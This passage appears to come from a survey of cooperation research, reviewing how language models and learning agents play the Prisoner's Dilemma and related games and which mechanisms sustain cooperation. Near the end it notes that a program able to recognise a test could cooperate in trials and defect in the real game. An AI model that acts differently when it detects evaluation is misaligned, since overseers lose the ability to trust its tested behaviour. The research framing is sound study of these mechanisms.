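The models knew that round 10 was the last, so by backward induction a player who cares only about points should defect in every round. Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-4.1 kept cooperating with some partners through round 9, then almost completely stopped in round 10. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated about as often in round 10 as in round 9. According to Affonso, people in similar experiments usually cooperate 10% to 20% of the time in the final round. Affonso thinks the Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, but concedes that they may not apply backward induction to this kind of decision.

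De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, found a similar split between developers, with one exception. The models played 20 rounds against scripted partners. Each payoff was 2 points higher than in the original table, which left the incentives unchanged. The partner followed either an extortion strategy like Press and Dyson's or a generous one that rewarded cooperation and often forgave defection. The experimenters also told the model whether the partner had a cooperative reputation, a competitive one or none, and showed it a picture of the partner's facial expression after each round.

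With generous partners, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated in the last round and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini 3 always cooperated if the partner had a good reputation, although neither Gemini 3 Pro nor Gemini 3.1 Pro ever cooperated in Affonso's last round. Last-round defection is apparently not a fixed trait of the Gemini models, and a sentence about the partner's character may be enough to make them cooperate.

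### Why the same models defect in a single round

In *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026), recent models told to maximise their own points in one-shot dilemmas nearly always defected. The study used different models, instructions and numbers of rounds from Affonso's, which may explain why their results seem to conflict.

The choice of models explains little of the difference between the two studies' results. Both studies included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, which cooperated 69% and 57% of the time in Affonso's.

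The number of rounds explains much of the difference in cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues also had the models play the same dilemmas repeatedly, still telling them to maximise their own points. On a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates, the average across four dilemmas was 0.59 in repeated play, up from 0.07 in one-shot play. Affonso's final round resembles a one-shot game because no rounds follow it. That was enough to make Gemini 3 Pro defect every time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still cooperated in 32% of final rounds, so the number of rounds doesn't seem to fully explain its behaviour.

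The instructions probably account for much of the rest. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) asked models to write strategies for the repeated game with an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude. Claude 4.6's neutral strategies always cooperated with each other, and its aggressive strategies never did. The rates were 88% and 1% for GPT-5.4 Mini, and 99.9% and 41% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which responded less to the instructions.

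GPT-4o cooperated at different rates in two studies of the one-shot game. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) stated no goal, and GPT-4o cooperated in 95 of 100 trials. When Tewolde and colleagues told it to maximise its points, it cooperated only about half the time. Li and Shirado's payoffs of 300, 200, 100 and 0 were exactly a hundred times those in Tewolde and colleagues' Prisoners' Dilemma, but the prompts differed in other ways besides the goal. Tewolde and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to think step by step and had it choose between A0 and A1, while Li and Shirado had it choose between giving points to a "partner" and keeping them.

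### Reasoning before answering

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Li and Shirado compared four pairs of models in the one-shot game, with 100 trials each. The table shows how many trials ended in cooperation.

| Developer | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o, o1) | 95 | 16 |
| Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking) | 96 | 3 |
| DeepSeek (V3, R1) | 3 | 0 |
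| Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 100 | 96 |

Cooperation fell sharply in two of the pairs. DeepSeek's was already near zero, and Claude's barely changed. GPT-4o and o1 differ in more than reasoning, so a better test is to make one model reason more. Li and Shirado did this with GPT-4o in a one-shot public goods game for four players. It contributed in 96% of trials when it answered directly and in 33% when it first worked through 15 steps. Asking it to reconsider its first answer also cut cooperation by 58%. They had not told GPT-4o to act in its own interest, but in one trial its reasoning steps ended with a reminder to ensure self-interest.

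Reasoning can reduce a group's earnings. Li and Shirado had groups of four models, drawn from GPT-4o and o1, play ten rounds of the public goods game without telling them how many rounds there would be. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by taking advantage of GPT-4o's contributions. But groups of only o1 averaged 740 points, while groups of only GPT-4o averaged 3,932.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result in a more complicated game. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, each copy received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pot. It could also join a group whose members could pay to reward or punish each other. GPT-4o contributed 13.7 tokens on average and Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed only 5.4, and in 69% of cases it gave 5 or fewer.

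Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran another reasoning model, o3-mini, at three levels of reasoning effort. Its average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens at the lowest level to 12.6 at the highest, so more reasoning doesn't always mean less cooperation. The share of very low contributions also rose, from 7% to 30%, so the copies were more divided at high effort.

Later evidence suggests that the effect depends on the game and the generation of model. In Affonso's ten-round games, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8% of the time without reasoning and 39.3% with it, while Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% and 26.5% of the time. In de Melo and colleagues' experiment, three reasoning models cooperated in 91% of rounds with generous partners and 18% with extortionate ones. We would expect this of players who can work out the incentives of a repeated game.

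Tewolde and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash defected in one-shot games whether or not it reasoned before answering. They speculate that developers now train all their models on text produced by reasoning models, so that even a direct answer reflects that reasoning.

### Comparison with people

About half of the people in Gächter and colleagues' one-shot experiments cooperated, a rate between the lowest and highest for language models. Testing whether models respond to circumstances as people do is more informative than comparing these rates.

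*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) compared five small open models with people who had played 100 rounds in an earlier experiment (T = 4, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0). People cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% when their partners kept changing. No model came close to reproducing that drop. Qwen 2.5 cooperated in every round of both versions, Gemma's cooperation rate fell only from 93% to 88%, and Phi's rose from 28% to 50%.

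This is weak evidence that the models are more cooperative than people. Gao and Raffo's prompt always used the colour blue for cooperation and listed it first, so a model that favoured the first option would look like a perfect cooperator. Affonso's random letters guard against this. Gao and Raffo also told the model to maximise its points while describing it as a human with limited ability to compute good strategies. They ran each version only once per model, and results for such small models may not carry over to the larger ones discussed above.

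De Melo and colleagues compared language models with people who had played nearly the same game. Whether the partner was generous or extortionate affected people too, but it accounted for far more of the variation in the choices of Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o than in people's. Repeated runs of a single model under the same conditions vary much less than individual people do, so they are a poor substitute for a sample of people.

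### Training a model on the game

A developer can also fine-tune a language model on the game, which means training it further. If the reward is the model's own points, the model learns like the agents in earlier sections, but it starts with tendencies from its previous training.

The effect of training depends on what it rewards. *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs* (2025) fine-tuned models on classic one-shot games. The models rarely settled on a Nash equilibrium before fine-tuning and did so much more often afterwards. In the Prisoners' Dilemma, that means defecting. Piche and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary reinforcement learning made initially cooperative language models more self-interested. Models they trained with Advantage Alignment, the opponent-shaping method from the previous section, earned more collectively and remained hard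 to exploit.

Tennant and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on the repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with moral rewards, such as a penalty for defecting against a partner who had just cooperated. The model applied some of what it had learned to other games with two players and two actions. These games look much like the Prisoners' Dilemma when described in a prompt, so this is a fairly easy test of whether the training carries over.

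It might not carry much further, because even models' existing habits don't transfer reliably. DeepSeek-V3 cooperated in 3% of Li and Shirado's Prisoners' Dilemmas and 23% of their public goods games, but contributed 72% of its tokens in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game. Llama 3.3 70B contributed 94% of its tokens there, but cooperated only 20% of the time in Affonso's games. Affonso also found that more cooperative models did not ask for less when bargaining over how to divide a sum.

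### Textbook answers and stated payoffs

A language model can recognise the Prisoner's Dilemma even when the prompt doesn't name it. Tewolde and colleagues used a prompt that never mentioned prisoners and labelled the actions A0 and A1, but in a sample answer Gemini 3 Flash identified "a classic Prisoner's Dilemma" and worked out that A1 was dominant. The models did better in this game than in the other dilemmas, and Tewolde and colleagues suspect this is either because it is simple or because it appears often in training text.

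Memorisation is hard to rule out because the newer models mostly follow the textbook advice, which is to defect in a single round and reciprocate in a long game. A model could do this by calculating or by repeating its training data. Changing the payoffs so that the familiar answer is wrong can separate the two. De Melo and colleagues did this with Harmony, the game in which cooperating is dominant. Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o cooperated only about 60% of the time, and GPT-4o sometimes justified defecting as matching its partner. Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated every time. The newer models evidently took the payoffs into account, although Harmony is an easy test because cooperating is better for everyone.

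Models can also be very sensitive to wording. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, describe GPT-3.5 as highly sensitive to the story around a game. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) tested GPT-4o on six Prisoners' Dilemmas in which one player moves first, using two versions of the instructions. The payoffs were the same in both versions, but one of the three measured choice rates fell from at least 86% to at most 8%, while the other two changed by no more than 10 points. Some researchers try several prompts and keep the one that gives the most consistent results, as in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025). That makes the results more stable but doesn't show how the model would behave with other wording.

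A language model may understand the payoffs and still not aim to maximise its own. Unlike the learners in earlier sections, it is given points only as numbers in a description, and its training rewarded other things, such as answers that people liked. If Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperates in the last round, it may have missed that defecting earns more points, or it may give weight to its partner's points, in which case it isn't in a Prisoners' Dilemma. Its success in Harmony makes a simple misreading of the payoffs less likely, but doesn't show which goal it has, because selfish and generous players both cooperate in that game.

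Asking a model for its reasons doesn't settle why it cooperates, because, as de Melo and colleagues note, its explanation may not reflect how it reached its choice. Telling it to maximise its own points is more useful. Given that instruction, the recent models that Tewolde and colleagues tested easily found the dominant action, so inability probably doesn't explain why the same models cooperate without the instruction. The clearest test would be to give each model the same game in the same words, with and without a stated goal. Affonso planned to vary the goal in this way but did not do so on a large scale.

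## Changing the one-shot game so that cooperation pays

A developer can train or instruct a model to be generous, but may not want to. The alternative is to leave the players selfish and change the game.

Some familiar remedies don't remove the incentive to defect. If the players can talk first but can't make binding agreements, each still gains by defecting. If Row publicly commits to cooperating, Column gets 5 by defecting. If a third party advises both to cooperate, each does better by ignoring the advice. Tewolde and colleagues leave all three out of their comparison of cooperation mechanisms for this reason. To work, a change has to make each player's payoff, or the other player's move, depend on whether that player cooperates.

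### Sharing rewards

Suppose each player gives a share s of its points to the other. Mutual cooperation still gives each player 3 points and mutual defection 1, because the players exchange equal amounts. A player who defects alone now keeps 5(1 − s) points, and the lone cooperator gets 5s.

Cooperation is dominant once s passes 0.4. Each player then keeps less than 60%, the limit given by Willis and colleagues' measure. If s is between 0.2 and 0.4, cooperating is better only against a defector. At s = 0.3, for example, a lone defector gets 3.5 and a lone cooperator 1.5, so the game is Chicken. If the values of greed and fear are swapped (T = 4, S = −1), the same share produces a Stag Hunt.

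With more players, the share of rewards that each must give away depends on how their actions affect each other. Willis and colleagues found that large groups may have to share almost all of their rewards in some dilemmas, while in others the required share need not grow with the group. Two games from earlier illustrate the difference, assuming each player splits the share it gives away equally among the others. In the public goods game with a multiplier of 1.5, the share has to exceed 1 − 1.5/n, which is 0.5 for three players and 0.95 for thirty. In the game where each cooperator loses 1 point and gives 3 points to every other player, a share above 0.25 is enough for a group of any size.

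If only Row gives 30% of its points to Column, defecting is still dominant for Row, because all of its payoffs shrink by the same factor. But Column now gets 1.5 by cooperating with a defector and only 1.3 by defecting. So Row defects and Column cooperates, which gives Row 3.5 and Column 1.5. Both do better than under mutual defection, but Row gets most of the gain.

Designers of learning agents can imitate reward sharing without moving any points by training each agent on a mixture of its own and its partner's rewards. Above s = 0.4, the agents learn to cooperate. But the owners still collect the original payoffs, so an owner who secretly trains an agent only on its own points gets a defector and collects 5 instead of 3. If both owners do this, each collects 1. Choosing what to train on is therefore a Prisoners' Dilemma with the original payoff table. To avoid it, the owners have to transfer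 real payoffs or be able to check each other's training.

### Delegating to a mediator

A mediator is a third party that plays for anyone who asks it to, following a plan that both players know in advance. Suppose it cooperates for both players if both delegate to it, but if only one delegates, it defects for that player. The table shows Row's payoffs.

| Row's choice | Column delegates | Column cooperates | Column defects |
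|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Cooperate | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 1 | 5 | 1 |

For Row, delegating is never worse than defecting, and it earns 2 points more if Column also delegates. If both players delegate, each gets 3 and neither can gain by switching.

Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because a player whose partner defects gets 1 whether it delegates or defects. A learner whose partner always defects therefore has no incentive to start delegating, but it loses nothing by trying. Once the partner sometimes delegates, delegating gives a higher payoff than defecting.

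The mediator needs no power over players who don't delegate to it, but those who do must trust it, because a dishonest mediator could cooperate for Row and defect for Column.

### Contracts and one-sided promises

Suppose a contract obliges anyone who defects to give f points to the other player. If both defect, the transfers cancel, and if both cooperate, there are none. A lone defector gets 5 − f and a lone cooperator gets f, so cooperating is dominant if f is more than 2. With f = 2.5, both players get 2.5 when only one defects.

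A penalty of f changes the original table in the same way as a reward share of f/5. To impose a penalty, a court or referee has to find out who defected, whereas sharing requires only the scores. If the referee catches only some defectors, the penalty has to be larger. A penalty of 2.5 works if the referee catches more than 80% of them, and a penalty of 10 works if it catches more than 20%.

The players might sign the contract voluntarily. Suppose it takes effect only when both accept it. If both accept, they get 3 points each, and if either refuses, they play the original game and get 1 each. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* describes a legal contract as a conditional commitment, because each party's commitment to honour it depends on the other's.

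Promises that each player makes alone are a less reliable way to get cooperation. In *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, Jackson and Wilkie (2000) let players make binding offers of payment before a game, and found that the outcome is not always efficient, even when everyone is fully informed and contracting is free. The original table shows how such offers can fail.

Say each player promises to pay the other 2.5 for cooperating. If both promises stand, the payoffs are the same as with the penalty of 2.5, and both players cooperate. But Row can do better by replacing its promise with two others:

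- Row will pay Column 10 if Row itself cooperates.
- Row will pay Column 1.1 if Column cooperates and Row defects.

The first promise makes it obvious that Row will defect. Column then gets 1.1 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so Column cooperates. Row ends up with 5 − 1.1 = 3.9 instead of 3.

Either player can find promises that earn it about this much, whatever the other has promised. Mutual cooperation yields only 6 points in total, so at least one player gets 3 or less and would gain by changing its promises. This strategy requires greed to exceed fear, as it does here. In the donation game, it would earn slightly less than mutual cooperation. A contract that needs both players' consent prevents the strategy, because Row cannot rewrite its side and still hold Column to the agreement.

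### Reputation

When partners keep changing, a record of past behaviour can replace the threat of retaliation by the same partner. Under one rule, everyone starts as "good", and players cooperate with good partners and defect against bad ones. A player who defects against a good partner becomes bad for the rest of the game. With the original payoffs, the defection gains the player 2 points once and loses them 2 in every later round, so the rule can sustain cooperation if the chance of another round is at least 1/2, the same threshold as for grim trigger.

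The rule allows defection against a bad player, so to apply it a player has to know the partner's past moves, whom the partner defected against, how those opponents had behaved before, and so on.

### Programs that read each other's code

*Program equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) starts from the fact that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. Two owners each submit a program, and each program reads the other's source code before it chooses C or D. If neither owner can gain by submitting a different program, the pair is a program equilibrium.

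The simplest cooperative program compares the other program's file with its own, cooperates if they are identical, and otherwise defects. A player who faces this program gets 3 by submitting a copy of it and at most 1 by submitting anything else, so two copies are an equilibrium. The players still move only once and transfer no points, but a player who switches programs now changes the other player's move.

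Exact matching is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that a single irrelevant comment in one of the files is enough to cause defection. Two owners who had the same idea but wrote their own code would get 1 point each.

#### Proving that the other program cooperates

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bárász, Christiano and colleagues (2014) built programs that reason about what the other program does, however its code is written. One such program cooperates if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. If its proof system proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit it.

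When two such programs play each other, the reasoning looks circular, because each one's move depends on what it can prove about the other's. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, resolves this. Under the theorem, a proof system that can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself.

If there were a proof that both programs cooperate, both would find it and cooperate. The proof system can prove this conditional from the programs' code. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove that both programs cooperate, so both find a proof and do so. Real programs can't search forever, but a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length gives the same result if the limit is high enough.

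Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, worked out how eight programs play each other, with payoffs T = 3, R = 2, P = 0 and S = −1. The equilibria fell into three groups, in which players always cooperated, always defected, or cooperated part of the time. The proof-searching program was the only program that appeared in every fully cooperative equilibrium.

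They then simulated populations in which programs with higher payoffs became more common. Every population ended in full cooperation, though often with a mixture of programs. Programs that always cooperate could survive alongside the proof-searching one, because they earn just as much once the defectors have gone. But a returning defector could exploit them, whereas no program in the set could earn more than the proof-searching program in a population of its copies. The outcomes of a few pairings depend on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs. When Duclaux and colleagues assumed the opposite answer, 95.9% of populations still reached full cooperation.

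#### Running the other program

A program can also simulate its opponent, but two programs that only simulate each other never finish. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this with a program that cooperates without simulating with a small probability, and otherwise does whatever the opponent would do against it. If that probability is 5%, the chain of simulations between two copies ends after about 20 steps on average. The last program in the chain cooperates and each earlier one copies that choice, so both copies always cooperate.

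Against a program that always defects, Oesterheld's program cooperates 5% of the time. It earns 0.95 and the defector earns 1.2, much less than the 3 the defector's owner could have earned by cooperating. Oesterheld compares the program to tit-for-tat, with the simulation replacing the previous round. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer found programs of this kind that support a much wider range of equilibria. They also proved that programs that use simulation can't achieve everything Tennenholtz's programs can unless they share a source of random numbers.

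### Cooperating with similar programs

Companies rarely publish all of an agent's code, and a neural network can hardly take another network of its own size as input. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2022) therefore gave each program a single number that measures how different the two programs are.

In the simplest example, each owner submits a threshold for their program. Each program receives a reported difference, which is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each program. It cooperates if the reported difference is no higher than its threshold. If both thresholds are 1, the reported difference never exceeds 1, so both programs always cooperate.

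Suppose Row lowers its threshold to 0.9. Row's program now cooperates 80% of the time, and Column's cooperates 90% of the time because the programs have become less similar. With T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, this lowers Row's average payoff from 3 to 2.9, so Row has no reason to do it.

With T = 5, however, Row's payoff would rise to 3.08. Column's cooperation falls only half as fast as Row's, and near mutual cooperation it must fall at least (T − R)/(R − S) times as fast as Row's to deter Row. That ratio is 1/3 when T = 4 and 2/3 when T = 5, which is also the minimum discount factor for tit-for-tat in each game. For the original table, the owners would need a signal that reacts more strongly to small differences.

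A causal reasoner can accept this result because Row's choice of threshold affects how Column's program behaves. This argument is different from the symmetry argument for cooperating with someone who thinks like you.

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that a suitable measure of difference can support every outcome that full access to the code can, including lopsided ones in which one player always cooperates and the other only sometimes does. But in games like the donation game, the best equilibrium gives both players the same payoff if the measure treats them alike and meets a few other natural conditions.

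They also tested whether neural networks could learn this kind of cooperation in a game where each action is a complicated function instead of a choice between C and D. Mutual cooperation paid −1 and mutual defection −5. The two networks took turns learning the best reply to each other. When they started from random policies, they generally ended in mutual defection across 26 runs. In 28 other runs, the researchers first trained each network to do well against both a copy of itself and random opponents. After this stage the networks cooperated almost fully, but they unlearned much of it when they began to adapt to each other. They ended in partial cooperation in 26 of these runs, and the average payoff over all 28 was −2.77.

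### Comparing mechanisms with language models

Tewolde and colleagues gave several of these mechanisms to the same six language models, again telling them to maximise their own points. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Every combination of models played four games:

- the Prisoners' Dilemma, with T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0;
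- a public goods game for three players;
- a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns;
- the Traveler's Dilemma, in which each player names a number from 2 to 5 and gains by naming one slightly lower than the other's.

For mediation and contracts, each model designed and proposed a mediator or a contract, all the models voted on the proposals, and each then decided whether to use the winning one. In the repetition and reputation games, there was an 80% chance of another round, and the models could see the last three rounds.

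Before running the experiments, the researchers proved a theorem that covers all these mechanisms. If every player prefers some outcome to an equilibrium of the original game, mediation and contracts can sustain that outcome as an equilibrium. Repetition and the fuller form of reputation can too, if another round is likely enough. The theorem doesn't rule out bad equilibria, and everyone defecting remains one under every mechanism.

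The table shows how much of the gain from cooperation the models achieved, from 0% if everyone defects to 100% if everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | Four games | Prisoners' Dilemma only | Four games, after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 10% | 2% |
| Repetition | 59% | 77% | 99% |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 32% | 41% | – |
| Reputation, including partners' partners | 23% | 36% | – |
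| Mediation | 70% | 83% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 84% | 100% |

Nearly all of the lead that contracts had over mediation came from the public goods game, where contracts achieved 88% of the possible gain and mediation only 47%. In the Prisoners' Dilemma, contracts did about as well as mediation and slightly better than repetition. Repetition fell behind mainly in the public goods game and the Traveler's Dilemma, where it achieved about a third of the possible gain. In the trust game, repetition did better than contracts.

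Mediation did worse than contracts partly because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to the winning mediator. The right move was easier to see when a contract was in force. One good proposal was often enough for the whole group, so weak designers did little harm.

Contracts can also move points from one player to another. The version of Gemini without reasoning averaged 114% under contracts, more than it would have earned from universal cooperation, while Claude averaged 56%. In the public goods game, Claude earned less on average than it would have if everyone had defected, though this result varied greatly between runs.

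Reputation worked poorly, and it seemed to work even worse when the models also had information about their partners' earlier partners. In theory, players need that information to tell justified defection from exploitation. The models even cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record yet.

The last column shows a simulated population that began with equal shares of the six models and in which models that earned more became more common. Without a mechanism, selection removed the remaining cooperators. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it removed the models that used the mechanism badly, and cooperation became almost universal. The researchers could not run this test for reputation. The simulation selects only among six existing models, so it doesn't show how well the mechanisms would work against a model trained to exploit them.

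#### Telling models how similar they are

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine language models how similar they were to the other player, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Six models always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. GPT-4o chose more or less at random, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% but never above that.

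The switching points are reasonable for an evidential reasoner, depending on what the score means. Suppose T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0. If the score is the chance that both players make the same choice, cooperating has the higher expected payoff when the score is above 75%. If the score is the chance that the other player copies the reasoner's choice, and the other player otherwise defects, the threshold is 50%. The second reading appeared most often in the models' written reasoning.

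In these experiments, though, the score was not guaranteed to predict the other player's behavior. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude cooperated at high scores even when the prompt said that the scores came from comparing random dice rolls or coin tosses.

Kundu and colleagues also calculated real scores from the models' answers to existing tests. Scores based on agreement on moral questions led to 73% of the gain from cooperation, but those based on a very hard knowledge exam led to only 2%, because the models' answers to it differed so much. When the models instead rated each other's answers and explanations, they usually achieved 55% to 73%. The researchers rank their better results just above mediation, but they compare their figures for the Prisoners' Dilemma with averages over four games. Compared with the figures for the Prisoners' Dilemma alone, 73% is lower than the results for both repetition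 and mediation.

### A solution or a different game?

All of these mechanisms change the game. Reward sharing and contracts change the payoffs, a mediator adds an action, and the other mechanisms let one player's move depend on information about the other. Defecting is still rational in the original game, but the argument for it no longer applies once the game has changed.

Changing the game is still useful if selfish players would agree to the change. They would accept the contract or the mediator described above because each can gain and neither can lose. But if they must opt in, both may stay out, and mutual defection remains an equilibrium. Imposing a penalty above 2 or a reward share above 0.4 eliminates that equilibrium, but this requires an authority.

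| Change | What the players need from outside |
|---|---|
| Reward sharing | Payoffs that can change hands, and someone to enforce the transfer |
| Mediator | Trust that it will follow its published plan |
| Contract | Evidence of who defected, and someone to collect the penalty |
| Reputation | Accurate records, and a good chance of meeting future partners |
| Visible source code | Assurance that the published program is the one that plays |
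| Similarity score | A score that reflects how the programs behave in this game |

Some payoffs can't be transferred. Tewolde and colleagues give the example of an object with sentimental value, which is worth less to whoever receives it.

Duclaux and colleagues proved that the two changes that rely on transparency depend heavily on what the last column lists. Suppose each player can always replace its program with one that acts differently but looks the same to the other player. Then the only stable outcomes in which neither player picks a program at random are those of the original game, so in the Prisoners' Dilemma both players defect. Testing a program before the game doesn't help if the program can recognise the test, because it can cooperate in every trial and defect in the real game.

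## From the two-action game to simulated worlds and markets

In every game so far, a player cooperates by choosing C. Outside these matrix games, cooperation is usually not a single action. Two fishing crews that want to preserve their fishery have to decide every day where to fish and how long to stay. They can hold back a little or a lot, and each sees some of what the other is doing before the day is over.

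Leibo and colleagues introduced the sequential social dilemma to study such cases. Agents act in a simulated world for many steps, and cooperation and defection are properties of their whole policies. The world counts as a social dilemma if some policies can be classed as cooperative and others as defecting, and their scores against each other meet the same conditions as the payoffs in a matrix-game social dilemma.

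### Gathering and Wolfpack

In Gathering, two agents move around a grid and collect apples, which are worth 1 point each and grow back after a fixed delay. Each agent can also fire a beam, and an agent that takes two hits disappears from the game for a while. Hits earn no points, but removing the other agent lets the shooter collect apples alone.

In Wolfpack, two agents play wolves hunting prey. When one wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a certain distance gets a reward, and the reward is larger if both are there.

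The researchers estimated a payoff matrix for each world in four steps.

1. They trained pairs of independent Q-learners, which used small neural networks instead of tables, in many versions of each world. In Gathering, they varied how quickly apples grew back and how long a hit agent stayed out. In Wolfpack, they varied the bonus for hunting together and how close the second wolf had to be.
2. They measured how the trained agents behaved, by counting shots in Gathering and the wolves present at each capture in Wolfpack.
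3. They grouped the policies by the conditions that had produced them. Gathering policies from worlds with plentiful apples and short absences stood for C, and those from worlds with scarce apples and long absences stood for D. In Wolfpack, C came from worlds with a large bonus and a large capture distance, and D from worlds where both were small.
4. They drew policies from the two groups, let them play each other for an episode, and entered the scores in the matching cell of the matrix. They repeated this until the averages settled.

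Agents fired more often when apples were scarce or a hit removed the other agent for longer. When apples were plentiful, an agent had no reason to shoot because being alone did not help it collect them faster. Most of the Gathering worlds that qualified as social dilemmas were Prisoners' Dilemmas. The greed comes from having all the apples to oneself. The fear arises because two shooters take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone, while an agent that never shoots gets none. Wolfpack produced Prisoners' Dilemmas, Chicken and the Stag Hunt.

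In *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017), larger neural networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering, however scarce the apples were, and more cooperative in Wolfpack. This is probably because aggression is the harder policy to learn in Gathering, while cooperation is harder in Wolfpack. A shooter in Gathering has to aim at a moving target, but an agent that only collects apples can mostly ignore the other. In Wolfpack, hunting together takes coordination that hunting alone doesn't. A payoff matrix doesn't capture this difference, because two worlds can have the same payoffs and differ in which policy is harder to learn.

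The estimated matrices are also limited because they describe a choice between two ready-made groups of policies, which the learners never faced. The learners changed their policies a little at a time, and many of the intermediate policies belonged to neither group.

### The Coin Game and a tit-for-tat for simulated worlds

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, used a world much closer to the payoff matrix. Two players, each with their own colour, move on a five-by-five board where coins of both colours appear. A player earns 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Cooperating means leaving the other player's coins alone. Foerster and colleagues also tested LOLA in a version of this game.

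We can estimate rough payoffs by assuming that two players who want the same coin each get it half the time. For every pair of coins, one of each colour, each player then gets 1 under mutual cooperation and 0 under mutual defection. A lone defector gets 1.5 and a lone cooperator gets −0.5. This is a donation game with b = 1.5 and c = 0.5. Lerer and Peysakhovich's scores for trained agents give about T = 109, R = 68, P = 2 and S = −56 per game. These payoffs have the same order, but with more fear than greed.

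Agents trained on their own points learned to take every coin. Those trained on the sum of both players' points learned to take only coins of their own colour, but a selfish partner could exploit them. Lerer and Peysakhovich combined the two policies into a version of tit-for-tat.

In a simulated world, an agent can't reciprocate by just copying its partner's last move, because a move such as a step to the left isn't in itself cooperative or selfish. Their agent instead estimates how much the partner gained by its actual move, compared with the move a cooperative policy would have made, by simulating how the game would continue in each case. It adds up these gains, and once the total passes a threshold, it switches to the selfish policy just long enough for the partner to lose more than it gained. Then it goes back to cooperating.

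Two of these agents averaged 63 points each, close to the 68 of unconditional cooperators. A partner earned 33 points more by cooperating with the agent than by defecting against it. The researchers also tried a grim trigger agent that treated any unexpected move as a defection. Two grim trigger agents averaged only 2 points, because a board has many equally cooperative routes and the agents punished each other for taking one they didn't expect.

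A new selfish learner learned to cooperate when trained against the tit-for-tat agent, but learned to take everything when trained against an unconditional cooperator. The method requires access to the partner's rewards and an agent that can simulate the world. It also assumes that any two cooperative policies are compatible and divide the gains in the same way.

### Harvest and Cleanup

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, studied larger groups in a world now known as Harvest. Apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and an area the agents have picked bare stays bare until the episode ends. Each agent does best in the short run by picking quickly, but the group does best if everyone leaves some apples.

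Groups of independent Q-learners went through three phases. For about 900 episodes they moved at random, and there were plenty of apples. Then they became good at finding apples and stripped the map, until they were collecting less than half as many as before. From about episode 1,500 the harvest recovered, and it ended slightly above its original level.

The agents had learned to shoot each other with a beam that removed its target for 25 steps, so fewer of them were picking at any one time, but they had not learned restraint. When only one of twelve agents could shoot, it took over a territory and harvested sustainably inside it. Shooting counted as defection in Gathering, but here it raised the group's total. Shooting also made the agents' incomes more unequal on maps where they could keep each other out.

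Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, added Cleanup, in which five agents eat apples that grow only if a separate body of water is clean enough. Waste builds up in the water constantly, and each episode starts with too much of it for any apples to grow. An agent earns nothing while it is away from the orchard cleaning, but any agent can eat the apples that grow as a result. Cleanup therefore requires some agents to do work, rather than to hold back as in Harvest.

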